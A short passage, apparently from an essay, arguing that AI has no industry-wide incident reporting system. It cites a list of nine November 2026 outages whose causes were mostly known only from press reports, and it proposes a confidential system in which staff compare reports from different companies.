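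AI has no equivalent system that covers all the industries that use it. Hochstein listed nine outages from six days in November 2026 in Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, and had to rely on press reports for their causes. Microsoft published a detailed explanation and the FAA gave one to Congress, but much less is known about most of the others. Companies have reasons to say little, since an admission can help people suing them or attackers trying to exploit the same flaw. A confidential system would reduce those worries, but it would need staff to compare reports from different companies, because a bank and a hospital that each reported a brief fault might not realise that the same model had caused both.
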